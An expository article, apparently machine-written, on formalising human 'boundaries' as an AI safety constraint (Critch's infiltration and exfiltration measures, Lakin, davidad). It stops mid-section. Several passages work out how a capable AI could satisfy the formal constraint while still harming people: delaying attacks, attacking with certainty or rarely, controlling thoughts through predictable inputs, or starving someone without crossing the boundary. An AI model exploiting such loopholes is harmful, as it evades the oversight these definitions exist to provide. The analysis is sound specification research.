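# Boundaries and membranes as definitions of a protected human sphere

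## The idea of a protected boundary around each person

In AI safety research, a boundary is the part of a person, or of any other living system, through which influence normally passes in and out. Some writers call it a membrane. Since 2022 a small group of researchers has tried to define a person's boundary in terms of causation and information, so that people could forbid an AI system far more capable than themselves from breaking through it. Most of this work consists of forum posts and their comment threads, and the researchers still disagree about parts of the definition.

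The proposal is less ambitious than teaching a machine everything people value. It starts from a rule that most people already accept, that no one should interfere with others by cutting them, drugging them, locking them up or tampering with their minds. Among humans the rule can stay vague, because people roughly agree on what it covers and courts settle the unclear cases. A vague rule stops working when the machine reasons better than the people who wrote the rule. The machine may find a plan that fits the wording but defeats the purpose, and the rule's writers cannot ban a plan they are unable to think of. They therefore need a definition of interference that gives the right answer even in cases nobody considered.

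The obvious rules for respecting a person's boundary don't work. "Do not touch them" would rule out a handshake but allow a siege. "Do not affect them" would rule out saying good morning and, read strictly, nearly everything else. "Do nothing they would object to" leaves the whole difficulty of working out what people want.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whose 2022 posts started the current discussion, draws on biology for his idea of a boundary. Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, quotes Critch's definition of a boundary as "the approximate causal separation of regions" in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network. Critch's examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local network, two social groups that keep apart, and a national border. In each, the inside runs largely by its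 own rules, and the outside reaches it mainly through a few openings. The word "approximate" is needed because no such separation is perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the boundary of one's own body among those whose exact location is unclear.

### Why boundaries and not preferences

A more familiar way to make an AI system safe for people is to have it learn their preferences and act on them. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. His main reason, given in a discussion of confining an AI to a box, is that preferences are subjective and can only be inferred from behaviour, while different observers can often verify a boundary "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables", a measure explained below. Chris Lakin, who has done much to collect and explain these ideas, gives a simple example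 in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024): respecting a bacterium would mean leaving its membrane intact, which doesn't require knowing what the bacterium wants.

Preferences also change. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, but Critch knows of no counterpart for preferences, and he asks where one could come from other than the preferences themselves. This is a problem for any system meant to satisfy people, because it could succeed by changing what they want, and they would approve afterwards. Critch describes letting someone alter your preferences as a way of opening a boundary. On that view, we have to settle who may change a person's preferences before we ask what those preferences are.

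Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, suggests that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries, because parties with little else in common can still agree on a norm stated in widely shared concepts. He calls this speculation and suspects that it contains a theorem, but does not prove one. As a human precedent, he cites the Belmont Report, the American code of ethics for research on human subjects. He reads it as a set of instructions for how science, a highly intelligent non-human institution, must treat people, and respect for their autonomy is among its strongest principles.

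One weakness of the argument from counting bits is that two observers get the same count only if they have divided the world into the same variables and assigned the same probabilities to what happens. Critch's own measure is relative to a chosen probability distribution over histories of the world. A count also doesn't show whose boundary deserves protection. Bacteria have membranes, but nobody proposes that an AI system should spare all bacteria. A comment under Lakin's post on safety raises a similar problem about a single cell. Many viruses do not puncture a cell; the cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients, and the commenter could not say what distinguishes the two without mentioning preferences. Fences and borders raise a related difficulty, because law and custom decide where they run, and these differ from place to place.

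A narrower claim is still useful. Once people agree whose boundaries count and how to describe them, it should be easier to check whether something broke through a boundary than whether the person inside is getting what they want.

### Who works on boundaries, and what each wants

The people involved want different things from the idea. Critch wants a basis for cooperation. He came to boundaries from game theory and thinks they can play a special role in bargaining because all parties can verify them. He hopes for "boundary protocols", rules for when and how a boundary may open by agreement.

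David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", led the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for almost three years before handing it to Nora Ammann (ARIA, 2026). In a written dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and Dalrymple, 2024), he says his ultimate goal is formal injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, against excluding humans from cooperation. He is mainly concerned with the boundaries of humans, and he agrees with Lakin that protecting them would secure much of safety but not all of it, since clean air and clean water, for instance, would need separate rules. He would prefer Critch's protocols to his own version if they worked, but he does not see how to fill in the mathematics.

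Lakin proposes defining an agent's safety largely as the preservation of its boundary. He calls this bare minimum safety. An intact boundary keeps the agent alive and in charge of what is inside it, but does not make good things happen to it. His bolder working hypothesis, in Lakin (2023), *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, is that most active harm from AI, if not all of it, amounts to a forceful violation of the causal separation between humans and their environment. For example, murder would violate a physical boundary, and mind control would violate an informational one.

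Scott Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) treats boundaries more generally, as any division of the world into an inside and an outside that stay independent of each other. The inside can be an animal, an algorithm or an idea that spreads from mind to mind. Garrabrant cares about boundaries because a theory of decision has to treat the world as a function of an agent's actions, which requires a line between the agent and everything else. He writes that a boundary maintains privacy by keeping information in, and maintains free will by preventing outside features from controlling the inside.

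Describing organisms requires only a definition that works for nearly all of them nearly all of the time. Dalrymple and Lakin need one that holds even when a capable adversary looks for exceptions, which is much harder to provide.

### The mathematical tools

A handful of concepts from probability theory carry most of the later argument.

Critch models the world as a *Markov chain*, a process whose future depends on its past only through its present. In snakes and ladders, for example, a counter's next position depends only on its current square and the roll of the die. Critch's model takes the state of the entire world at one tick of a clock, and a transition rule gives the probability of every possible state at the next tick. He knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics. Garrabrant distrusts models that place an agent in a predefined linear time. Dalrymple considers a single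 global clock clearly inadequate, though he thinks a partial ordering of causes might be enough for his purposes.

The same game illustrates *conditional independence*. Two variables are independent if learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. The counter's square one turn ago and its square one turn from now are not independent, since a counter that was on square 3 is unlikely to reach square 90 two rolls later. But for anyone who already knows the present square, the earlier one adds nothing. The two are then conditionally independent given the present square. In symbols, $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ when

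$$P(X \mid Y, Z) = P(X \mid Z).$$

A *Markov blanket* applies this to a thing and its surroundings. A set of variables forms a blanket around the thing if, once you know their values, the inside and the outside provide no further information about each other. Lakin uses the example of someone shining a light at you. The light acts on your eyes, which send signals to your brain. If that is the only route, a scientist who has a full record of the signals learns nothing more about your brain by inspecting the lamp. Your brain affects the world by a separate route, through speech and movement. Because the blanket is defined by probabilities, it need not coincide with any visible surface, although skin and sense organs are natural places to look for one.

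In practice, Markov blankets leak. Lakin mentions viruses in the air, which can affect him in ways he cannot control, and the faint fields that his brain gives off. Zarncke (2025) goes further in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* and says that no true Markov blankets exist around real agents. His program, which searches data for agents, accepts a blanket as long as the leak, measured in bits, stays below a small threshold.

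*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that someone would need to find out the variable's value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip carries 1 bit of information. The location of a prize behind one of eight equally likely doors carries 3 bits. A flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A flip of a coin with two heads carries none.

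*Mutual information*, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, measures how much of that uncertainty a second variable removes. Suppose Ann flips a fair coin and writes the result on a slip of paper. The coin and the slip share 1 bit. If she writes down the wrong result one time in ten, they share about 0.53 bits, and if she picks what to write at random, they share nothing. Two variables can never share more bits than either carries, so a two-headed coin, which carries none, shares no information with anything.

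*Conditional mutual information* asks the same question of someone who already knows a third variable:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z).$$

Conditional mutual information is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$, so it can measure how much a blanket leaks, not only whether it does. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a lamp is on, and Ben sees the lamp and forms the correct belief about it. The lamp and his belief share 1 bit, but given the signals from his eyes they share 0, so the blanket is intact. Now suppose a second fair coin, hidden from Ben, sets an implant in his brain to make him cheerful or gloomy. Someone who knows all the signals from his eyes can still learn the result of the second coin from his mood. That is 1 bit that reached the inside without passing through the senses. If the implant produces the wrong mood one time in ten,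 the leak falls to about 0.53 bits. Critch's definition of a boundary adds up such leaks, inward and outward, over time.

The amount of shared information depends on what the observer holds fixed, and extra knowledge can raise it as well as lower it. Two independent coin tosses share no information, but someone who knows whether they match can work out either result from the other. The number of bits also doesn't measure harm, because a single bit can distinguish a living person from a dead one, while a large amount of random noise may do no damage.

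*Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy* (2026) is favorable to Critch's concept but raises the concern that the Markov blanket version turns a metaphor into mathematics and brings unjustified precision to something inherently approximate. This is a fair warning against trusting the numbers too much, but it is less persuasive as a reason to stay informal. Anyone can test a formula on an awkward example and find that it gives the wrong answer, which is not possible with a notion of a boundary loose enough to fit every case.

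### What a definition has to settle

One commenter under Lakin's post on safety asked whether it would pierce your boundary if he distracted you by speaking, destroyed all your food without touching you, enclosed your house in concrete while you were in it, or showed you an advertisement that he knew would lead you into a bad trade. Another predicted that every definition would fail in one of two ways. If the boundary were narrow, there would be easily stated ways to torture or destroy the person inside without crossing it. A wide boundary would overlap with everybody else's, and people would have to cross it constantly, so the definition would need a theory of implied consent to separate acceptable crossings from violations. The commenter gave no proof, as a reply in the same thread pointed out, but the dilemma is a good test for each proposal.

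Critch detects a boundary crossing by measuring information that arrives by the wrong route. Dalrymple proposes to look for the point at which an ordinary model of the person stops predicting well. The same event can count as a crossing under one definition but not the other.

It is also unclear whether information that arrives through the expected channel should ever count as crossing the boundary. Ordinary speech enters through the ears, and so would the words of a machine that could talk anyone into anything. One commenter on Lakin's account of Markov blankets remarked that it is little comfort to know that an attacker can hijack you only through the expected channel. But counting all incoming information as a crossing would include every conversation.

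The examples of the food and the concrete suggest that the rule may not cover control over a person's surroundings at all. Neither act needs to send anything through the skin or directly alter a thought. If a definition doesn't count them as crossings, an AI system could comply with it while the person it is meant to protect starves.

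## Critch's definition of a boundary and of information crossing it

Critch's definition covers living systems in general, from a single cell to a person to humanity as a whole. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (October 2022) sets four conditions. A living system must be part of the world. It must have a boundary that approximately separates its inside from everything else, so that causes on one side mostly do not act directly on the other. Some features of the boundary must carry influence outward, and others inward. Finally, the boundary and the inside together must make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

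He calls this kind of boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because influence enters through one channel and leaves through another. The rest of his post expresses the four conditions mathematically.

### Dividing the world into four parts

Critch writes $W_t$ for the state of the world at tick $t$ of his Markov chain. He stresses that this is the world itself in full detail, not anyone's simplified picture of it. A starting distribution and the transition rule together determine the probability of every possible history of the world.

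He then divides each state of the world into four parts:

- $V$, the inside state, such as a person's thoughts and organs. Critch's word is "viscera".
- $A$, the active boundary, which the inside mainly controls. It corresponds to the person's actions.
- $P$, the passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls. It corresponds to the person's perceptions.
- $E$, the environment, which is everything else.

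Together, the four parts must specify the whole state of the world, with no detail counted twice. They need not be regions of space, though it helps to picture them that way. Critch wants the concept to cover social boundaries too, and he writes in a reply to *Boundaries vs Frames* that these are often hard to express in terms of particles.

The word "mainly" is important because few features of a body are controlled by only the inside or only the environment. Wind can push an arm that its owner is trying to hold still, and people choose where to point their eyes. In the comments, Garrabrant doubted that sorting every feature into $A$ or $P$ would produce natural categories, since some features will seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch suggested sorting them with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. With two contributors,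 each one's share is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds when the other has already contributed. A feature would go into $A$ if the inside has the larger share in controlling it, and into $P$ if the environment does. This guarantees an answer for every feature, once someone has listed the features. Garrabrant still found the forced split too approximate for his taste.

With four parts now and four parts at the next tick, there are sixteen possible direct influences. A perfect boundary allows twelve of them.

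| From (now) | to $V$ (next) | to $A$ (next) | to $P$ (next) | to $E$ (next) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| $A$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $P$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $E$ | no | no | yes | yes |

Two of the four missing arrows point inward. The environment may not directly change the inside ($E$ to $V$) or directly set the person's actions ($E$ to $A$). The other two point outward. The inside may not affect the environment except through action ($V$ to $E$) or directly determine what the senses register ($V$ to $P$).

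The fastest permitted route from the environment to the inside therefore takes two ticks, one to reach perception and one to go from perception to the inside. The fastest permitted route out also takes two ticks, one for a thought to become an action and one for the action to change the environment.

### The two formulas

No real boundary is free of all four forbidden influences, so Critch measures how strong they are. *Infiltration* covers the two inward arrows:

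$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi) = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; \mathrm{Mut}\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Mut}$ is conditional mutual information, $\phi$ is the chosen probability distribution over histories of the world, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ is some way of combining the results from all the ticks into one number.

The middle part measures how much the complete state of the environment would help an observer predict Ann's next inside state and next action, if the observer already knew her current inside state, actions and perceptions. That amount, in bits, is the infiltration at that tick. It is zero if the boundary is intact, because anything in the environment that could affect Ann at the next tick would already show in her perceptions.

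*Exfiltration* is the mirror image and covers the two outward arrows:

$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\phi) = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; \mathrm{Mut}\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

This time the observer knows everything except Ann's inside state and predicts what happens around her and what reaches her senses. If learning her thoughts improves the prediction, information about them got out by a route other than her actions.

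The formula for infiltration holds Ann's present inside state fixed, as well as her perceptions, for two reasons. First, the environment is full of facts she already knows. If she read the newspaper on the table an hour ago, its contents predict a good deal about her thoughts, but nothing is getting into her now. Second, some attacks can be detected only by taking her present state into account. Suppose a fair coin determines whether Ann gets a drug that reverses her mood. If her mood was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the coin alone doesn't help predict her mood afterwards. But given her earlier mood, the coin completely determines the later one, and the formula correctly gives 1 bit.

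Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues used a similar quantity before Critch, in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014). They wanted a procedure that could identify living individuals from raw measurements, even on another planet. They divided the world into a system $S$ and an environment $E$ and computed $I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$, the new information that flows into the system at each step. Their system has no separate boundary, so everything Ann sees or hears counts as an inflow. Critch excludes ordinary perception from the count by assigning it to a separate part of the model.

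The two projects also interpret a high number differently. Krakauer and colleagues treat it as a sign that the analyst has chosen the wrong unit and should redraw the line, while Critch takes it to mean that something crossed the boundary. The formula doesn't determine which interpretation is right. If infiltration stays low for years and then suddenly jumps, something has probably crossed the boundary, but if it is always high, the boundary is probably in the wrong place. Both measures also depend on the probabilities that the analyst assigns to histories. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) describes this dependence as a drawback of the earlier measure.

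### A worked example

Suppose a dispenser in Ann's room contains either a stimulant or a sedative, with equal probability, and its contents are the only thing in $E_t$ that matters. Suppose also that the model puts Ann's sense receptors into $P$ and the rest of her skin into $V$.

In the first case the dispenser is sealed, but it has a light that shows red for one drug and green for the other. The light reaches her eyes at one tick, and at the next she forms a belief about the contents. At the first tick her inside state has not changed yet, so there is nothing to predict and infiltration is 0. At the second, infiltration is also 0, because an observer who knows the state of her eyes can already tell what she is about to believe, and looking at the dispenser adds nothing.

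In the second case there is no light, and the drug seeps through Ann's skin and makes her alert or drowsy at the next tick. An observer who knows only her present state has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she will be alert or drowsy. Knowing the contents of the dispenser removes all of that uncertainty, so infiltration is 1 bit. If her body reacts in the opposite way one time in ten, about 0.469 bit of uncertainty remains even when the observer knows the contents, and infiltration is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bit.

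| What happens | Uncertainty about $V_{t+1}$, knowing $V_t, A_t, P_t$ | Uncertainty when $E_t$ is also known | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has seen the light | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The drug seeps through her skin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The same, with a 10% chance of the opposite reaction | 1 bit | 0.469 bit | 0.531 bit |

For exfiltration, suppose the fair bit inside Ann is her secret answer to a yes-or-no question. If she says it aloud, exfiltration is 0 because the answer passes through her actions. If a scanner instead reads it from her brain's electrical fields, exfiltration is 1 bit.

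The formula can also miss the seeping drug. Suppose the dispenser has its light after all, and Ann sees the colour shortly before the drug gets through her skin. The drug enters by the same route and has the same effect, but her perceptions and memory already contain the bit. The contents of the dispenser therefore add nothing to the prediction, and infiltration is 0. The formula detects only information that a complete description of Ann did not already contain, and it would also miss a drug that was certain to be the sedative.

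The length of a tick also matters. If a tick lasts a whole second, the light can reach Ann's eyes and change her belief before the tick ends. The formula holds fixed the state of her eyes at the start of the tick, before they registered the colour, so it gives a full bit of infiltration for an ordinary act of seeing. Ticks must be short compared with the time a signal takes to pass through the senses. Critch leaves the resolution of the time steps to future work and doesn't consider it crucial. It may not be crucial to the idea, but the formula gives wrong answers when the steps are too long.

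### Combining the ticks

Each formula produces a number for every tick, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ combines these numbers into one. Critch mentions averaging, discounted averaging (in which later ticks have less weight) and taking the maximum, but does not choose between them.

The choice between the average and the maximum determines whether rare attacks show up in the measurement. If the drug seeps in once during 100 ticks and nothing else leaks, the average infiltration is 0.01 bit and the maximum is 1 bit. A boundary that leaks 0.01 bit at every tick has the same average, though nothing dramatic ever happens to the person inside. A limit on the average would therefore permit both cases or rule out both.

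Discounting makes this worse, because an AI system that had to keep the total low could do so by delaying an attack. If each tick has 5% less weight than the one before, and the weights add up to 1, a 1-bit attack at the first tick contributes 0.05 bit to the total. The same attack fifty ticks later contributes about 0.004 bit.

The maximum avoids both problems, but it gives a hundred attacks of 1 bit the same score as one. And if an infection, which is nobody's fault, has already carried 20 bits into Ann's body, later attacks below 20 bits leave the maximum unchanged. An allowance for each tick, combined with a limit on the total, would be harder to exploit than any of the three.

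Even the maximum reveals a rare attack only if the attack's timing is fixed. Suppose that at every tick there is a 1% chance that the dispenser leaks and makes Ann alert or drowsy at random, and that otherwise she stays as she was. Infiltration is then about 0.045 bit at every tick, so the maximum is also about 0.045 bit. Mutual information is an average over everything that might happen, so an improbable attack contributes little to each tick's infiltration, even before aggregation.

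### The decision rule and the fourth condition

So far nothing in the mathematics mentions decisions. Critch brings them in by asking when an outsider could describe a person as someone who decides. He defines a *decision rule* as any function

$$r : V \times A \times P \to \Delta(V \times A).$$

The inputs are the current inside state, action and perception, but not the environment. The symbol $\Delta$ means that the output is a probability for every possible combination of next inside state and next action.

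If Ben is thirsty and holding a glass of water that feels cold, a decision rule might predict that he will drink with a probability of 95% and feel better afterwards. The rule cannot take into account whether the water contains a tasteless poison, because that is a fact about the environment. If it does, what happens to Ben depends on something that his thirst, grip and senses do not reveal, and the rule predicts wrongly. A decision rule can match what happens only when infiltration is zero.

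A rule fits if it predicts what the person will do, even when that is foolish. Critch's first illustration is a reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem and picks at random among the actions that come close to maximising expected utility, but he thinks a rule that settles for "good enough" is more realistic. How well the rule predicts the person's actions can serve as a measure of information crossing the boundary.

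The *situation rule* does the same for the other side:

$$s : A \times P \times E \to \Delta(P \times E).$$

It uses everything except Ben's inside state to predict what the world around him will do and what will reach his senses. It works perfectly only when exfiltration is zero. In a card game, for example, the other players respond to Ben's bids and his face. As long as they have no access to his thoughts, a description of the table predicts just as well without them.

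The fourth condition is that the system's decisions keep the whole arrangement going. In Critch's terms, a decision rule has to remain a good description over a stretch of time, so the boundary must stay fairly intact and the person's own choices must not make the rule invalid. The matching requirement for the situation rule is that the environment stays hospitable enough, which Critch offers as a definition of having a niche. The fourth condition is deliberately circular, since the rule helps to preserve the conditions under which it is true. Critch's justification is that self-perpetuating systems last longer, so there are more of them around to be noticed.

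This explains why the condition describes most organisms, but it doesn't justify requiring the condition for protection. A firefighter who goes into a burning building to save a child may make a choice that ends her own decision rule, and someone who refuses further treatment for a fatal illness makes such a choice knowingly. Neither has given up the claim not to be drugged or controlled, but an AI system that applied the fourth condition strictly to individuals might conclude that they had. For protecting people, it seems better to use self-preservation as a clue to where living systems are, but not as a test of who is entitled to a boundary.

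The condition can also be too easy to meet. Because $V$, $A$ and $P$ are complete physical states, the laws of physics, applied to a body with an intact boundary, already have the form of a decision rule. They still predict correctly after the person has died. Telling the living from the dead requires either restricting the rules to those that look like decision-making or replacing the complete states with coarser ones, such as beliefs and intentions. Critch introduces a family of rules with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and mentions compressed versions of the four variables as a topic for a later post. But he says only the rule's inputs and outputs matter for his purposes.

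### Lakin's simpler version

Most newcomers probably meet the definition in Lakin's retelling, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which has three parts instead of Critch's four. The parts are a person, a boundary and an environment, and each develops over time. The person and the environment each interact with the boundary, but not directly with each other. Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration across the boundary, which is the Markov blanket.

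Lakin points out that Critch splits the boundary into two parts, $A$ and $P$, and says that a more thorough version of his own post would have done the same. He is right that the split is unnecessary for explaining the basic idea. Leaving it out also lets him avoid arguing over which features belong to $A$ and which to $P$.

But the merged version, read literally, protects a person's thoughts while allowing someone else to move her body, which is a serious violation. Suppose electrodes on Ann's arm make her hand sign a contract or push it away, depending on a fair coin. In Critch's division, the coin directly sets her next action. This is the forbidden arrow from $E$ to $A$, and infiltration is 1 bit. In the merged version, her hand is part of the boundary, which the environment is always allowed to act on, so the corresponding measure, $I(V_{t+1}; E_t \mid V_t, B_t)$, is 0. Her seeing the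 signature afterwards doesn't count as a violation either, because it is ordinary perception.

Lakin's version is also narrower because it counts only inward crossings. He describes exfiltration as a loss of privacy and compares it to mind-reading. He would like to prevent it too, but doubts that anyone except the person concerned can reasonably do so. He may be right about a stranger who guesses your thoughts from your choice of words, though this is not exfiltration in Critch's sense, because words are actions. But a rule for AI systems could forbid using a machine to read thoughts from the fields around the brain as easily as it forbids infiltration.

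Critch also distinguishes infiltrating a boundary from violating it. A crossing that follows a person's own decision rule does not violate that person's boundary. The simpler version treats every infiltration as a violation, even one the person has agreed to, such as surgery under anaesthetic.

### How it compares with Garrabrant's frames and Friston's blankets

Critch describes his formalism as something like a Cartesian frame extended over time. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines such a frame as a set of acts, a set of states of the environment and a function that gives the possible world resulting from each pair. For example, if a driver can take the seaside road or the highway, and the weather can be rainy, cloudy or sunny, the frame is a table with a row for each road, a column for each kind of weather and an outcome in each of the six cells. The driver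 can choose either road whatever the weather.

In a frame, the separation between agent and environment is an assumption, so no cell of the table can show the weather affecting the driver's mind. A frame also has no time steps and no separate boundary. Critch adds both because he wants to measure how far the assumption fails. He avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agent-like.

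Garrabrant called the post his favourite on LessWrong in the past year, according to Lakin's compilation, and singled out the direction of the arrows as an improvement on his own thinking. He had been treating a boundary as separating inside from outside symmetrically. He already knew this was a mistake, but the post showed him how important a mistake it was. He still disagreed with Critch about what a boundary is. Critch treats it as a part of the organism, distinct from both the viscera and the environment, while Garrabrant would count it as part of both the agent and the environment, where the two overlap.

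Critch's definition resembles the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston even more closely. Friston's *free energy principle* treats living things as systems that keep their own surprise low, and his followers also divide the world into internal, external, sensory and active states. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) says that internal states cannot influence sensory ones and that external states cannot influence active ones, which correspond to two of the four arrows missing from Critch's diagram. Critch had finished a second draft before he found a nearly identical diagram in a 2022 book by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, and the agreement encouraged him. He had built his own version from scratch, using Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, because he could not work out from Friston's writings what counts as a decision or an action.

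Critch rejects the idea that organisms minimise surprise. He argues that many settle for what is good enough, and that they are more likely to exist because they keep themselves going as decision-makers than because they avoid surprise. He also thinks a theory of organisms as minimisers overlooks bargains in which several of them save energy together and use it for whatever they like.

Friston's condition also differs mathematically from Critch's, in a way that matters for people with memories. It is usually stated as an ordinary Markov blanket, as in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021), and concerns a single moment. In Critch's notation, it requires $V_t$ and $E_t$ to be conditionally independent given $A_t$ and $P_t$.

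Suppose Ann saw a flash yesterday that was equally likely to be red or blue, and a camera across the street recorded it. Today her eyes show no trace of the flash, but her memory of the colour still matches the camera's recording. Her inside and her environment therefore share 1 bit even for someone who knows the state of her boundary, so the condition fails. Infiltration is 0, because her next thought depends on her own memory and not on the camera. Critch looks at what changes from one time step to the next, and so avoids treating everything a person remembers as a breach of the boundary. Some versions of Friston's theory also restrict how influence flows over time, which makes them closer to Critch's.

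How well a blanket separates inside from outside depends on how it is chosen. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated two reacting chemicals that form spots, which grow, divide, compete for a substance they feed on, and die. He measured how much information the interior of a spot shares with a ring just outside it, in *nats*, a unit of about 1.44 bits. Without any blanket, they shared 0.075 nats. When he held fixed the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge, this rose to 0.130 instead of falling. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so someone who knows the flow can infer more about one side from the other. Holding fixed the concentrations at the edge lowered the shared information only to 0.061 nats.

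A thick blanket worked much better. Once Pearson held fixed a band of the surroundings about as wide as the spot's radius, the interior and the region beyond the band shared almost no information. But a thinner band screened off discs of the same size just as well where there was no spot. As Pearson concludes, this kind of screening occurs in any medium where influence spreads only between neighbours, so it does not distinguish an organism from any other patch.

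His test does not refute Critch's definition, because it concerns a single moment and a much simpler thing than a person, but the same difficulty arises for the definition. Let $V$ be the core of a stone, $A$ a thick shell around the core, $P$ a thick shell around that, and $E$ the rest of the world. If influence spreads only between neighbours and cannot get through a whole shell in one tick, none of the four forbidden arrows can occur, so infiltration and exfiltration are both exactly zero. They remain zero if the core is a person and a bullet passes through the shells one after another.

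In the dispenser example, the formulas detected the seeping drug only because the model counted ordinary skin as part of Ann's inside. If the skin had been part of $P$, the drug would have arrived by the permitted route. The formulas give sensible answers only if $P$ consists of the channels through which a person perceives. Critch's requirement that $P$ be "interpretable as 'perceptions' of the system" is the only part of the definition that excludes the rest of the body's surface.

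## When the other mind acts with certainty or can predict the person

Even if Ann is divided sensibly into parts, the amount of infiltration she suffers also depends on $\phi$, the probability distribution over histories of the world. Depending on $\phi$, the same attack with the same effect can score 1 bit, a hundredth of a bit or zero.

Suppose $E_t = 1$ if a machine attacks Ann at tick $t$ and $E_t = 0$ if it leaves her alone. The attack acts directly on her brain and makes her unconscious at the next tick. Otherwise she stays awake. Nothing in her present state or perceptions reveals which it will be. If the attack has probability $q$, the infiltration at that tick is

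$$-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

This is the whole uncertainty about Ann's next state, because knowing $E_t$ removes all of it. If the machine decides by tossing a fair coin, infiltration is 1 bit. If it attacks with a probability of 0.99, infiltration is about 0.08 bit, and if it is certain to attack, infiltration is exactly 0. These values follow directly from Critch's formula. Mutual information measures how much someone would learn by finding out whether the machine attacks, which is nothing if the attack was already certain.

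A rule that penalised only infiltration would therefore give the same score to a machine that always attacks Ann and one that never does, and the worst score to a machine that tosses a coin to decide whether to attack.

Rare attacks also score low. An attack with a probability of 0.001 contributes about 0.011 bit, whether it kills Ann or only makes her left hand slightly warmer. Any tolerance for small leaks, such as the threshold in *Unsupervised agent discovery*, permits attacks that are rare enough. With an allowance of 0.01 bit per tick, a machine could attack with a probability of about 1 in 1,160 at every tick. If a tick lasts a tenth of a second, it would attack about once every two minutes on average.

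An analyst could instead score each event after it happens, by how improbable it was. The one-in-a-thousand attack would then score about 10 bits, but an attack that was certain to happen would still score zero.

### The exact condition on the decision rule

Critch's condition for a perfectly fitting decision rule does not have this gap. It requires that

$$P(v', a' \mid v, a, p, e) = r(v, a, p)(v', a')$$

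for every combination of states, including every state $e$ of the environment. In the example, Ann loses consciousness if $e = 1$ and stays awake if $e = 0$. A rule that ignores $e$ cannot predict both, so no decision rule fits her perfectly, even if the machine attacks every time and $e = 0$ never occurs.

Critch writes that the assumption behind decision rules holds exactly when infiltration is zero. This is true if $\phi$ gives every state of the environment positive probability. If $\phi$ gives some states zero probability, infiltration can be zero even though no decision rule fits.

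The exact condition is hard to use as a measure, though, because everybody fails it. For any human body, some state of the surroundings, such as an explosion a metre away, would change the inside directly. To measure how badly someone fails, an analyst has to combine the results for different states of the surroundings. Averaging them requires probabilities, which brings back the original problem. Taking the worst case gives Ann the same score whether or not anything explodes.

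### Interference that the victim's own state gives away

Infiltration can also be zero when the attack isn't certain in advance, as long as the victim's present state reveals it. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, describe two variables, each either 0 or 1, that copy each other's values at every step. If they start out different, both alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

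Suppose one variable is Ann's mood and the other is the setting of an implant, which is modeled as part of the environment. The two are always opposite, so anyone who knows her present mood also knows the implant's setting and can predict her next mood. Looking at the implant adds no information, so infiltration is 0 even though the implant alone produces every mood she has.

Ay and Polani compare this with a second case, in which the variables never interact and each reverses its own value. Ann then has naturally regular mood swings. Both cases produce the same records with the same probabilities, so nothing calculated from $\phi$ alone can distinguish them. Someone could distinguish them by changing the implant's setting by hand and watching whether Ann's next mood changes.

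The example is contrived, but a capable machine could come close to it. Suppose it follows a fixed program that chooses what to do to Ann based only on her earlier states, all of which have left traces in her memory. Her present state then determines the machine's next action, so the machine could control her every thought with an infiltration of 0. Its infiltration would be higher if it interfered at random.

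Critch's formula shares this weakness with *transfer entropy*, a standard measure of how much one series of events helps to predict another when the second's own past is already known. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) shows that when a variable's past predicts it very well without causing it, measures of this type can be zero even though another variable is its sole cause. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy can overestimate the flow of information as well as underestimate influence. It credits a source with effects that depend on two variables jointly, as when a drug reverses whatever mood Ann was in. Underestimates are more dangerous here because they can leave an attack undetected. Overestimates matter less, since Ann has a complaint against whoever gave her the drug even if, strictly speaking,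 no information flowed from the drug to her mood.

### Measures based on intervention

Ay and Polani propose a different measure, *information flow*. It uses the probabilities that would result if someone forced the environment into a given state, written $\mathrm{do}(e)$, and not merely observed it there. In its simplest form, the flow from $E_t$ to $V_{t+1}$ is

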